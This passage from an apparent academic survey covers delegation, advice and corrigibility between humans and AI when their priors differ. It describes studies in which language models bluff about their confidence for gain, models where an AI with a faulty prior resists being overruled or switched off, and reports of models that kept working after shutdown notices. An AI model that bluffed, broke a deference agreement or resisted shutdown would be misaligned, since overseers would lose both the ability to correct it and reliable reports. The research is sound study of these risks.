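Such fine-tuning requires the AI to know the human's prior. If the human started at 0.49, a green report would no longer be enough. Kosterina (2022), in *Persuasion with unknown beliefs*, found that a sender hedges when it does not know the receiver's prior and plans for the worst case. Alonso and Câmara showed that the sender can still gain if the receiver's possible priors are close enough together.

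### AI advisers in recent work

Several 2026 studies of advice involving AI allow the adviser and listener to have different interests, or the listener to misread the advice, but assume that their priors are common or at least known.

In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a human expert advises someone who may also consult an AI. The expert can predict the influence of the client's prior and of the AI's answer, and adjusts the recommendation to offset both. For example, if the client gives equal weight to the expert's advice and to a prior estimate of 0, an expert who wants the client to settle on 10 will recommend 20. If the expert has misjudged the prior estimate and it is really 5, the same recommendation will leave the client at 12.5.

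In *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, Guo and Spiess (2026) considered an AI that shares a busy human's goals and chooses which facts about a case to show them. In a simulation with housing data, showing up to ten well-chosen facts about a home worked better than showing all 43, because some facts misled a human who took them at face value. The AI can identify misleading facts because it and the human have the same prior in the main model, an assumption Guo and Spiess name as a limitation. If their priors differed, the AI might leave out a fact because the human would draw a conclusion from it that was wrong by the AI's prior but right by the human's. To an outside observer, this would look much like an AI hiding a failed test.

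Language models with a conflict of interest may not exploit it as theory predicts. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a number between 0 and 1 and told them to advise someone who wanted to guess it. Each model's payoff was highest if the guess was too high by a fixed amount, such as 0.12. In theory, an adviser with a bias of 0.12 can credibly say only whether the number is above or below 0.26. Under ordinary instructions, the models tended to report the true number plus 0.12. A listener who knows about the bias can subtract it, so the exaggeration gains the adviser nothing.

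The subtraction works partly because the models saw the exact number, so their priors had no effect on their reports. An adviser with only partial evidence would also shift its report towards its own prior, and the shift would be larger when the evidence was weaker. The human would then have to know the adviser's prior and the quality of its evidence, as well as its bias.

Confidence reports are harder to correct. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user who can do a task herself or pay an AI agent to attempt it. The agent knows whether it is likely to succeed, reports high or low confidence, and collects its fee even if it fails. The user does not know whether the agent is honest or how able it is, and she sees how it performs only when she hires it. Arghal and colleagues proved that honest reporting cannot be an equilibrium when the game has two rounds.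 If the user expected honesty, she would blame bad luck for a failure after a confident report, so a bluff would not hurt the agent's reputation.

A language model then played the agent's role and was told its true probability of success, so any distortion had to come from incentives. It reported high confidence on 98% of the tasks it was likely to complete and 56% of those it was likely to fail, so a confident report was only about 1.8 times as likely for the first kind of task as for the second. When the model answered real mathematics questions and had to judge its own chances, its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.10 outside the game and by 0.19 inside it.

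By their calculation, a user who took the reports at face value would lose 68% of what she could have gained from an honest agent. If she understood the agent's strategy, she would recover less than a third of that loss. She could subtract 0.12 from every report, but she could not tell which confident reports were bluffs when the agent uses the same words for easy and hard tasks.

The user's prior about the agent's honesty and ability is common knowledge in this game, and the 68% figure assumes that this prior matches the actual population of agents. But the language model underestimated its chance of being hired after a confident report, putting it at about 68% in situations where the user was certain to hire it. Partly for this reason, it bluffed on only 72% of the hard tasks where the theory predicted it would always bluff. A model that predicted its users better might bluff more.

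Correcting for bluffing can hurt a user whose prior is wrong. Arghal and colleagues also considered a population in which every agent is strategic but the user's prior about them may be mistaken. When more than 73% of the agents were highly able, a user who corrected for bluffing did worse on average than one who believed every report, because her mistaken prior led her to turn away agents worth hiring.

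## When to hand over the decision

A human who takes advice still makes the decision, but could instead let the AI decide. In the deployment example, suppose again that only the AI sees the test result. Even after a fail, its probability of "safe" is 0.692, which is above the threshold of 2/3, so an AI in control deploys the update whatever the test shows.

| Arrangement | Expected payoff, human's prior | Expected payoff, AI's prior |
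|---|---|---|
| Hold the update back | 0 | 0 |
| Let the AI decide | −0.50 | 0.70 |
| Human decides after seeing the result | 0.20 | 0.68 |

The AI knows more than the human, but its knowledge doesn't help the human if the AI does the same thing whatever it learns. According to the human's prior, handing over the decision is worse than doing nothing.

The size of the disagreement matters less than whether it changes the decision. An AI with any prior between 1/3 and 8/9 would deploy after a pass and hold back after a fail, just as the human would. An AI that starts at 0.88 is therefore as good a delegate as one that shares the human's 0.5, but delegating to one that starts at 0.9 is worse than not delegating. A slightly better test would also solve the problem, because if it were right 82% of the time instead of 80%, the original AI would hold back after a fail, and the value of delegating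 would rise from −0.50 to 0.23.

A human who can see and understand the AI's evidence never expects to do worse by keeping the decision, because they can always copy the AI's choice. They need some other reason to delegate, such as the time it takes to study the evidence, or that the AI might look harder for evidence if it makes the decision.

### Trusting an expert with every decision

Someone who puts an AI in charge of a server cannot list in advance every decision that will come up. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, asked when a person should be willing to give an expert power of attorney, so that the expert makes any decision on their behalf. They assumed that both want the same outcomes. The answer is a condition called *total trust*: whenever the principal learns that the expert expects a quantity to be at least t, the principal expects that too.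 In symbols,

E_H(X given that E_A(X) ≥ t) ≥ t, for every quantity X and every number t,

where E_H is the principal's expectation and E_A is the expert's. Dorst and colleagues proved that a principal expects to do at least as well by delegating, whatever the decision, exactly when this condition holds.

The human in the deployment example does not totally trust the AI. The AI expects at least 0.07 from deploying after either result, so the human gains no information from learning this and still expects −0.50 from deploying.

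Half of the proof generalizes this case. Suppose the principal expects X to be less than t, given that the expert expects it to be at least t. The expert then chooses between X and a sure payment very slightly below t. The expert takes X exactly when they expect it to be at least t, and in those cases the principal would prefer the payment. For the other half, Dorst and colleagues start from a decision the principal would not delegate and construct a quantity on which total trust fails. This quantity is the payoff from one of the options minus the payoff from following the expert.

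A two-state example illustrates total trust. A human assigns a probability of 0.5 to an update being safe. An expert assigns 0.8 if the update is safe and 0.1 if it is harmful, so the expert is closer to the truth either way. If a bet on whether the update is safe pays 1 for the right answer and −1 for the wrong one, the human expects 0 from choosing alone and 1 from letting the expert choose. If the expert's probabilities were instead 0.2 when the update is safe and 0.8 when it is harmful, the expert would always pick the wrong side, and the human would expect −1 from letting the expert choose.

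A human can have total trust in the first expert without copying the expert's numbers. The expert says 0.8 only when the update is safe, so a human who hears 0.8 should become certain that it is safe. The expert stays at 0.8 because they are unsure of their own opinion and still give a 20% chance to the state in which they would have said 0.1.

Dorst and colleagues note that if an AI knows its own probabilities, a human who totally trusts it must adopt those probabilities on learning them. After a failed test, the human would have to move to 0.692 instead of 0.2. A human who would do this after every result has a prior that could have produced all of the AI's posteriors, which makes it a common prior. So if the human and the AI have no common prior, there is always some decision the human would rather not hand over.

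Trusting the expert's probabilities for yes-or-no questions is not enough to justify handing over the decision either. Dorst and colleagues found a case with three states in which a principal has this kind of trust. Whenever she learns that the expert gives an event a probability of at least t, she gives it at least t too. A gamble pays 29, −3 or −13, depending on the state. Her probabilities for the states are 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27, so she expects to lose 0.26 by accepting it. All three opinions the expert might hold favour the gamble, so an expert in control always accepts it. The expert's choice therefore gives her no information, as with the AI that always deploys.

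### Delegating only some decisions

Total trust concerns only beliefs, so handing over every decision requires more if the AI's values may also differ from the human's. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) proved that it requires the human to share the AI's preferences between acts after learning its beliefs and values. The human must then also think one event at least as likely as another whenever the AI thinks it more likely. The theorem assumes that the AI knows its own beliefs and values, that it maximizes expected utility, and that the range of possible acts is wide.

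People can reasonably delegate to their doctor or accountant because they hand over only certain kinds of decision. Herrmann and colleagues give the example of a bet on rain. A ticket costs x and pays 1 if it rains, and the principal does not know in advance what x will be. She gives rain a probability of 0.5. She knows that the agent's probability will be 0.6 if it is going to rain and 0.4 if it is not, so she considers the agent far too cautious.

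She should still let the agent decide rather than decide alone. If the price x is 0.5, she expects to gain nothing by deciding alone, but she expects to gain 0.25 by delegating, because the agent buys the ticket only when it will rain. If x is 0.9, the agent never buys, but she would not have bought either. Delegating doesn't make her worse off at any price. She would do better still to hear the agent's opinion and then decide herself. For example, if the agent said 0.6 when the price was 0.9, she would want to overrule it and buy.

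For less clear-cut cases, Herrmann and colleagues weigh how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how well its values align with the principal's, and its *reach*, meaning the options and problems it has access to.

Handing a decision to someone better informed can leave you worse off if their values differ from yours. In one example, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and Alice can open it or leave it. If she decides for herself, she opens it and gets 2 on average. Bob learns one value that the box does not contain. If he wanted what Alice wants, his decisions would bring her 2.33 on average. But he values opening the box either 4 more than she does or 3 less, with equal probability, so his decisions bring her only 1.92. His information raises her average by 0.33 and the difference in values lowers it by 0.42, so she should open the box herself.

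Reach can matter even when beliefs and values are identical. Suppose Alice faces one of three boxes at random, with average contents of 2, 0 and −1.67. She opens a box only when its average is not negative, so she expects 0.67. Bob follows the same rule but faces one of five boxes at random, Alice's three and two more worth 2.5 and 5 on average, so he expects 1.90. Alice would pay up to 1.23 to have him act for her. Greater reach can also hurt, because an AI with administrator access can repair a server that the human cannot touch but can also delete the backups. The human has to judge the extra options by their own prior, so two people with different priors may disagree about whether the same AI's reach is a benefit.

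*Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) shows that when people delegate only some decisions, the AI that performs best overall may not be the best delegate. In its model, a person sorts cases by the features they can see and hands over a whole category when they expect the AI to do better on it. Suppose the most anyone should pay for a flight is 500 on business trips and 300 on personal ones. If the two kinds of trip are equally common and a booking AI cannot tell them apart, it would minimize its average squared error by using 400 for both. But a user who knows the company's rules books business trips without help and hands over only the personal ones. The best delegate therefore uses 300, even though that would be a poor choice for an AI working alone.

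A designer might find a good delegate by watching which trips users hand over to the AI and retraining it on those trips. Greenwood and colleagues found in simulations that this often works, though it can settle on a delegate that is not the best available.

### Control, effort and coordination

So far we have treated the agent's knowledge and effort as fixed, but handing over control can change how hard an agent works. *The Limits of Authority* (Van den Steen, 2007) studies firms whose members openly disagree about the right course of action. Each member thinks their own decisions are better than the others', so each values control.

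Control is worth more to someone who receives more of the proceeds, which is a reason to give income and control to the same person. Suppose a project pays 1 if a team builds the right one of two designs, X and Y. The manager thinks X is right with probability 0.8, and the employee thinks Y is right with probability 0.7. Each owns half of the proceeds, and the manager decides, so the team builds X. The employee's half is worth 0.15 to the employee and 0.40 to the manager, so both would agree to trade it at a price in between. As with the ticket on the update, they would trade only because their priors differ. An outsider has no reason to think the trade makes the project more likely to succeed.

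Giving the employee control has a different advantage. In Van den Steen's account, an employee works harder on a plan they believe in, provided that effort is worth more when the decision is right. As an invented example, suppose an employee who puts in effort e succeeds with probability e if the design is right and never if it is wrong. Success pays each side 1, and effort costs the employee e²/2. The employee's best effort then equals the probability they assign to the design being right, which is 0.7 for Y and 0.3 for X.

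By the manager's prior, ordering X succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and letting the employee build Y with probability 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, so she should give the order. If she were only 0.6 sure of X, the probabilities would be 0.18 and 0.28, and she should delegate even though she thinks the employee's design is probably wrong. With these payoffs, she should delegate whenever she is less confident than the employee.

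The result reverses if effort mostly repairs the damage from bad decisions, because an employee who expects the manager's plan to fail will then work harder on it. Delegation may also demotivate an employee who depends on the manager's own work. In *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration* (Orzach and Quist, 2024), a manager who stays involved has more reason to put in effort that makes the employee's effort more productive.

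Delegation also harms coordination. Two teams that disagree about a file format will each work hard on their own choice and end up with systems that cannot exchange files. Van den Steen found that a firm whose employees disagree about which option is best has to rely more on authority, and less on incentives, than one whose employees merely have private reasons to prefer an option. A bonus for success can persuade someone who simply likes one format to choose the better one, but it gives someone who believes that format is better another reason to insist on it. A strong shared culture, in which people think alike, can ease the conflict between effort and coordination, though it has drawbacks.

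A manager who keeps control must still get the employee to comply. *Authority versus Persuasion* (Van den Steen, 2008) compares giving an order with running a public test that might change the employee's mind. Suppose success pays the employee 1, and the right choice raises the probability of success by 0.5. An employee who is 70% sure that Y is right expects to lose 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.20 by choosing X, and so obeys an order to choose X only if they would lose at least that much by disobeying. Now suppose the manager can run a test that is right 65% of the time.

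| Evidence | Employee's probability that Y is right | Penalty needed for obedience |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Test favours X | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Test favours Y | 0.81 | 0.31 |

If the manager can impose a penalty of only 0.10, the employee obeys an order only after a test that favours X, so weak authority and persuasion complement each other. If the penalty is 0.25, the employee obeys without any test but would stop after a test that favours Y. A manager with this much authority has less reason to persuade the employee and may end up worse off by trying.

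Van den Steen's main conclusion is that managers should persuade more when a project depends on the employee's effort. An order can make the employee choose X, but it doesn't strengthen the employee's belief in X, which the effort depends on. Persuasion also works better on employees whose pay depends heavily on success.

### Whether a delegate should think differently

In Che and Kartik's model, an adviser searches for evidence about demand, and giving the adviser control of the decision weakens that search, an effect they call complacency. In the earlier example, where the human expected demand of 0 and the AI expected 10, a measurement that everyone can see reduces the AI's loss by 176 if the human decides, but by only 80 if the AI decides. When the AI has a measurement, control reduces its loss by 4, because the human no longer chooses 2 units less than the AI would like. When it has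 none, control reduces its loss by 100, because the AI can act on its own opinion.

Che and Kartik proved that when both sides can search and everyone sees what either finds, the decision maker should never hand the decision to an adviser with a different opinion. If each side can hide what it finds, the best delegate is someone like-minded, but delegating to them is still worse than keeping the decision and consulting someone who disagrees slightly. They also cite Wouter Dessein's result that when an adviser already has the information but cannot prove it, delegating is better than listening to vague advice, as long as the two sides' interests are close.

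In *Optimally Biased Expertise*, Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues (2022) reached the opposite conclusion about whom to choose. In their simplest case, a president appoints a minister to pick one of two policies, R or L. The right policy gives both of them a payoff of 1, and the wrong one gives them 0. The president thinks R is right with probability 0.7. The minister can find out which policy is right, but doing so lowers his own payoff by 0.35. If he shares the president's opinion, he expects to gain only 0.3 from finding out, so he picks R without investigating and is right 70% of the time by her prior. A minister who gives R a probability of 0.6 expects to gain 0.4, so he investigates and always chooses correctly.

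In the full model, the minister can also choose what kind of evidence to collect, and he pays in proportion to how much it reduces his uncertainty. He looks mainly for evidence that would catch errors in the case he considers likely, so the president has a reason to appoint someone who leans the same way she does. The best minister's odds are the square root of hers, so if her probability is 0.7, she should appoint someone whose probability is about 0.6. The table assumes a price of information at which a minister who starts at 0.5 chooses to be right 80% of the time.

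| Minister's prior for R | Right when R is correct | Right when L is correct | Right overall, by the president's prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 95% | 44% | 80.0% |
| 0.60 | 89% | 66% | 82.2% |
| 0.50 | 80% | 80% | 80.0% |
| 0.25 | 27% | 98% | 48.0% |

The loss from a badly chosen disagreement is much larger than the gain from a well-chosen one. Having the minister who starts at 0.25 is much worse than having no minister, since the president alone could choose R and be right 70% of the time.

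The two sets of results differ mainly because the models make different assumptions about certainty. Che and Kartik's advisers have different best guesses but are all equally uncertain, so once an adviser has control, a different opinion gives no extra reason to search. When there are only two possible answers, as in Ilinov and colleagues' main example, a person whose opinion is closer to 0.5 is also less certain and has more to gain from evidence. The minister's doubt is therefore what helps the president, and a minister who disagreed by starting at 0.8 would investigate less than a like-minded one.

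The same effect would appear in the demand example if advisers could differ in certainty. An AI that shared the human's best guess of 0 but had a standard deviation of 20 instead of 10 would expect to gain about 376 from a measurement, compared with 80 for the human. The AI would rely on the measurement more than the human would like, but the human would lose only about 2.5 on average as a result.

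Ilinov and colleagues also note that Che and Kartik's adviser chooses how hard to look but not what to look for. This difference cannot explain why the two papers disagree about the best delegate, because the minister in the simplest case cannot choose what to look for either.

A further assumption explains why control weakens effort in only one of the two models. In Ilinov and colleagues' model, each policy is either right or wrong. If the president kept the decision, she could do no better than follow the recommendation of the minister she would have appointed. In at least one equilibrium she does follow it, and the result is the same as under delegation. When the decision is a number, such as server capacity, the decision-maker would adjust whatever number the adviser recommended, and an adviser who expects this has a reason to look for persuasive evidence.

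### When the delegate is an AI

The results about total trust and the value of a single decision assume only probabilities and payoffs, so they apply to an AI to the extent that its choices reflect stable ones. The results about effort depend on features of employment that an AI may lack.

Wages are the clearest difference between an employee and an AI. In Van den Steen's model, employees put less effort into a plan they doubt, because effort is a burden and their pay depends on success. An AI draws no wage, and whether it works less carefully on a plan it considers mistaken depends on its training. If it works just as carefully, the human can give orders without losing effort, which removes one argument for delegation. Ilinov and colleagues likewise assume that the agent bears the burden of investigating and the principal ignores it. With an AI, the human usually pays for the computation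 and can buy more of it, so there is less need to choose an unsure delegate who will investigate more. Their result could still apply to a model that has learned in training to keep its work short and therefore stops checking once it is confident.

Thousands of copies of one model may coordinate more easily because they start with the same prior, much like people in a firm with a very strong culture. A group of models from different developers doesn't have this advantage, but the copies also share the same mistakes.

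Van den Steen traces a manager's authority partly to the firm's ownership of its assets and to pay that depends only weakly on results. An AI usually owns nothing, and the human can cut off its access to the servers. This gives the human more power than most managers have, provided that the AI cannot get around the cutoff. Employees can also leave. Che and Kartik note that an adviser with a different opinion may need higher pay to take the job, because the adviser expects worse decisions from the person they advise. An AI cannot resign, so the human need not pay it extra for disagreeing, but the human also loses the warning that a resignation would give.

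Unlike an employer, a developer can also set the AI's objective directly. Ilinov and colleagues showed that, when decisions are either right or wrong, a suitable difference in preferences can have the same effect as a difference in beliefs. In the deployment example, the human could let the AI decide but tell it to deploy only when its odds exceed 18 to 1, nine times the human's own threshold. Those odds correspond to a probability of about 0.947, so the AI would deploy after a passed test, when its probability is 0.973, but not after a failed one. Delegation would then be worth 0.20 to the human instead of −0.50. But an AI that still judged outcomes by the original payoffs would expect to gain 0.08 by breaking the rule after a failed test.

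## Whether an AI that disagrees accepts being overruled

An instruction to hold back after a failed test works only if the AI follows it. Research has found that an AI that is unsure what the human wants often has good reason to let the human overrule it. That reason is much weaker when the AI knows what the human wants but thinks the human is wrong about the facts.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to the human, and switching off is worth 0. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but does not know U.

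A human who always chooses well allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Compared with the better of the robot's other two options, waiting therefore gains

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0) ≥ 0,

where E is the average over the robot's beliefs about U. The gain is strictly positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The human's decision gives the robot free information about U, and free information cannot make a standard expected-utility maximizer expect to do worse.

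*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering a hotel booking whose value to Alice could be anything from −40 to 60, with all values equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice accepts with probability 0.6, and the bookings she accepts are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, asking is only slightly better, worth 40.5 compared with 40 for booking at once.

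Such a thin margin matters because people make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the child an off switch. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, modelled the human as a full player who picks the wrong option with some probability. In their model, waiting beats acting at once when

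P(bad) × P(human stops it, if bad) × average harm > P(good) × P(human blocks it, if good) × average benefit.

The left-hand side is the harm that waiting prevents, and the right-hand side is the benefit that waiting loses. With the −40 to 60 hotel, Rob should ask unless Alice errs more than 31% of the time. With the −10 to 90 hotel, he should ask unless she errs more than about 1.2% of the time. Neth points out that Rob might also mishear her answer, which has the same effect as an error by Alice.

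Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, added a first stage in which the human sends the robot a set of choices, and the robot estimates the human's tastes from them. In 1,000 simulated cases with 30 noisy choices each, a robot that kept only its best estimate never deferred, while robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. The model assumes the prior is common knowledge, which Benavoli and colleagues concede is "unlikely to hold in real-world applications." *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) returns to this kind of game and keeps the assumption.

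### Private information under a common prior

In the original game, the human knows everything that matters. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each side private information but keeps the shared payoffs and common prior. In the paper's example, an AI has some code for deleting files. Only the AI knows whether the code is for the old or the new version of the operating system, and only the human knows which version the computer runs. All four combinations are equally likely.

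| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old version | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the human does best to allow the code on the new version and block it on the old one, and the pair average 1. They average 1.75 if the AI instead runs old-version code without asking and waits only when it has new-version code. An AI that wants exactly what a rational human wants can therefore have a reason not to wait.

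Communication can remove that reason. If the AI tells the human which code it has, the human can block both harmful combinations, so the AI can always wait and the average rises to 2. Garber and colleagues proved that always waiting is an optimal policy if the AI can pass on everything it has observed. They also found that letting the AI send a few more messages, but not enough to share everything, sometimes makes it wait less often.

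### When the disagreement is about facts

The result about full communication depends on the common prior. In the deployment example, the human and the AI want the same payoffs and can both see the test, but the AI may still expect a lower payoff if it defers. With its prior of 0.9, its expected payoffs are as follows.

| Who decides | AI's expected payoff | Cost of deferring, to the AI |
|---|---|---|
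| The AI alone | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.70 | – |
| A human without the test | 0 | 0.70 |
| A human who sees the test | 0.72 − 0.04 = 0.68 | 0.02 |
| A human who knows the truth | 0.90 | −0.20 (a gain) |

The human without the test still gives the update a 0.5 chance of being safe and holds it back, so the AI loses the whole 0.70 it expected to gain. The human who sees the test deploys 80% of safe updates and 20% of harmful ones. Under the AI's prior, this prevents 0.1 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.16 of harm and loses 0.9 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.18 of benefit. Sharing the evidence therefore reduces the AI's expected loss from deferring to 0.02, from the 0.70 it loses when the two share only goals.

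The AI can't distinguish a perfectly rational human with a different prior from one who makes mistakes. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which a value-learning AI will shut down when it should. One is that the AI knows what the human has observed, which the shared test satisfies. Another is that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown, but after a failed test, the AI thinks the human is asking for one. In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) note a similar problem among players who share the same preferences but have different beliefs about what those preferences are.

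The human's objection could change the AI's mind. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that a request to stop is credible evidence that carrying on could be disastrous. He criticizes a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley for describing what an AI prefers before anyone has asked it to stop.

How much a request should change the AI's odds that an update is safe depends on why the human makes it. To lower those odds from 9 to 1 to the threshold of 2 to 1, the human must be at least 4.5 times as likely to make the request when the update is harmful as when it is safe. If the human says "stop" whenever they lack evidence, the AI would need to think there was at least a 78% chance that they had found out whether the update is safe. If the AI knows that the human is relying only on their prior, the request gives it no evidence about the update.

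Thorstad is mainly concerned with catastrophes, where weaker evidence can be enough. If the loss from a harmful update were 8 instead of 2, the AI would still deploy at 0.9, but a request 1.125 times as likely for a harmful update as for a harmless one would bring it to the threshold. The request must still carry some information.

### Doubting its own prior

In the off-switch game, the robot is willing to wait because it is uncertain about the human's preferences. A natural remedy for factual disagreement is therefore an AI that doubts its own prior. Suppose it gives some weight to the possibility that the human's prior of 0.5 is better, and uses the weighted average of the two priors. If nobody can run a test, it must give the human's prior a weight of 58% before it holds the update back. If both see the test, a weight of 3% is enough, because that lowers the AI's prior just below 8/9,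 and a failed test then takes it below the threshold.

This remedy can make an AI less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants produces less value for the human, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. An AI that doubted every prior this much would also give up accurate ones.

Neth adds that uncertainty may not be enough. An AI that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may prefer not to learn, because new evidence could mislead it. An AI that suspects it will not update correctly may also prefer not to learn, and no AI can be certain of updating correctly, because exact Bayesian updating is too demanding. These are reasons to expect exceptions, but they don't show how common exceptions would be.

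### When the prior is badly wrong

Suppose a fault in training gives the AI a prior of 0.999 for every update. It then expects 0.997 from deploying alone and 0.799 from deferring to a human who sees the test, so it expects to lose about 0.20 by deferring, instead of 0.02. The AI has less reason to accept correction as the fault inflates its confidence.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how this can happen with a mistaken objective. In its example, a programming error gives the AI a reward function with the wrong sign in 10% of cases. In half of those, the AI takes an action that lowers the human's payoff by 50, whatever the human tells it. This lowers the average payoff by 2.5, which is more than the maximum possible gain of 2. Adding an option to shut down makes no difference, because the faulty AI has no doubt about the sign of its reward function. Carey notes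 that a mistaken prior can cause the same failure.

A correction can also be too weak to overcome a prior that is only moderately wrong. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) describe a robot helping a person build one of two shapes from blocks. The next block must go on the side for the shape the person wants, but it could go on the side or on top for the wrong shape. A side placement is therefore only twice as likely if the person wants the right shape. If the robot initially gives the wrong shape a probability above 2/3, it will complete that shape wherever the person places the block.

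Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this with a robot that treats the person's move as a deliberate signal. It reasons that someone who wanted the other shape would have chosen a move that made this clear, so it can now infer the intended shape from a block on the side. This works because the person knows which shape they want. A human who says "stop" as clearly as possible can reveal what they believe about an update, but that belief may still be wrong.

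*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that learns a human's preferences from repeated orders. If the human sometimes errs and the robot's model is correct, the robot does better by occasionally disobeying. If the model leaves out something the human cares about, the robot disobeys too often and may do worse than one that always obeys. Irrelevant extra features in the model make the robot more obedient and do not stop it from eventually learning the right preferences.

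Milli and colleagues suggested a trial period in which the robot obeys the first ten orders while checking how often it would have agreed with each order, judging from that order alone. If it often disagrees, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In their simulations, this improved results for robots whose models were missing features and did not harm the others. But the check relies on an estimation method that ignores the prior, so that the robot almost always agrees with a first order. They had no equally simple check for a fully Bayesian robot, whose prior may outweigh the order. They concluded that designers should "err on the side of obedience" until models improve.

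### Deference as a rule

Milli and Carey draw different lessons from an AI whose obedience depends on the benefit it expects from obeying. According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), researchers have debated whether this kind of obedience is desirable or a flaw. Carey preferred a small, carefully checked piece of code that makes the AI stop when told, because it could work even if the prior and the objective were both wrong. In his example, this code lets the human choose a cautious plan worth 0.9 on average.

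The rule governs only what the AI does when it receives the order, so an AI with a faulty objective may still have an incentive to avoid receiving it. Carey also considered rewarding the AI for shutting down. A large reward made even a sound AI shut itself down. When the reward equalled what the AI would give up, its behaviour depended on trivial advantages or disadvantages.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes making deference a value in its own right. The AI has five objectives in strict order of priority, with deference and keeping the switch available above truthfulness, low impact and the task. No gain on the task can outweigh deference, including the 0.08 the AI expects from deploying after a failed test. Thorstad makes a similar point with a dog that would like to eat something unpleasant but drops it when told. The dog still wants to eat it, but it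 also has a preference about what to do when its owner asks.

One objection is that an AI built this way will also follow a human who is wrong. Training a model to hold this value is also difficult in practice. Thorstad reviews experiments in which some language models kept working despite being told of a shutdown, though clearer instructions reduced or eliminated this behavior.

Thorstad also warns of a *safety tax*, the performance an AI loses to a safety measure. His example is agents that Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained to be neutral about how long they run. In a simple game where an agent can collect more coins by extending its run, a neutral agent does so only about half the time, however many coins are available. An AI that ranks deference first need not lose performance this way, because it can prefer to keep running until someone tells it to stop.

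### Accepting a test in advance

The human and the AI could instead agree to act on the result of a test. The AI gives up nothing by agreeing if the test is accurate enough that both would make the same decision after seeing either result. With priors of 0.5 and 0.9, the test must be right at least 82% of the time. If the AI's prior were 0.99, the test would have to be right about 98% of the time.

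The AI may accept a weaker test if the human will otherwise hold the update back. By the AI's own prior, its expected payoff is 0.68 from following the original 80% test and 0 without an agreement. The AI's incentive changes once it knows the result. Promising to follow the test lowers its expected payoff by 0.02 compared with deploying alone, but keeping the promise after the update fails lowers it by 0.08. The agreement therefore needs something to enforce it, such as a switch that the human controls or an AI that values keeping its word. Both sides must also agree beforehand on what the test shows, or they may dispute the result.

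### Why the human might keep the switch

An AI can know more than the human and still have a worse prior, and the human often cannot tell whether its confidence comes from evidence or from a fault. Suppose the human thinks that the AI's prior of 0.9 is either sound or the result of a training fault, in which case the right prior is 0.5. Both will see the test result. Overruling the AI after a fail lowers the expected payoff by 0.02 if its prior is sound and raises it by 0.70 if it is not. The human should therefore keep overruling the AI after a fail unless they are more than 97% sure that its prior is sound.

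If no test is available, holding the update back loses 0.70 if the AI's prior is sound and gains only 0.50 if it is not, so the human should let the AI deploy once they are more than 42% sure that its prior is sound. They can do this and still keep the switch, which they may want for other decisions because they cannot totally trust the AI without a common prior.

The loss from letting the human overrule the AI depends on how accurate the AI's prior is and on what evidence the human can see. Suppose 900 of 1,000 updates are safe, as the AI expects. A human who follows the test blocks 180 safe updates and stops 80 harmful ones, for a total payoff of 680, compared with 700 if the AI deploys everything. If only 500 are safe, the totals are 200 for the human and −500 for the AI. These figures leave out the time the human spends reviewing each update. A human who has no test and relies on a prior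 of 0.5 blocks every update and gets 0 in both cases, losing the full 700 if the AI was right.

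## Procedures for reaching agreement without a common prior

A human who overrules an AI decides what happens to the update, but both keep their probabilities and will disagree again about the next one. Researchers have looked for two kinds of procedure that would bring the probabilities together. In the first, the parties talk until their beliefs fit a common prior. The second uses no priors and requires only that each party's stated probabilities match its track record.

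### Talking until a common prior fits

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, treats alignment as a problem of reaching agreement. There are M tasks and N agents, some human and some AI. Each task has up to D possible states and an objective f, which gives every state a score from 0 to 1, such as how helpful or how safe an answer is. Each agent has its own prior and its own private information, and the agents take turns announcing the score they expect. They have agreed when, for every task and every pair of agents i and k,

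P(|Eᵢ(f) − Eₖ(f)| ≤ ε) > 1 − δ,

where Eᵢ(f) is the score agent i expects after the last message. Nayebi calls this ⟨M,N,ε,δ⟩-agreement. With one task, two agents and a common prior, this is the kind of agreement Aaronson studied, which takes at most 1/(δε²) messages however many states there are.

The procedure deals with one task at a time.

1. The agents announce their expectations. Each listener rules out the states in which the speaker would have announced something else.
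2. They check whether some single prior could have produced everyone's current posteriors. If not, they return to step 1.
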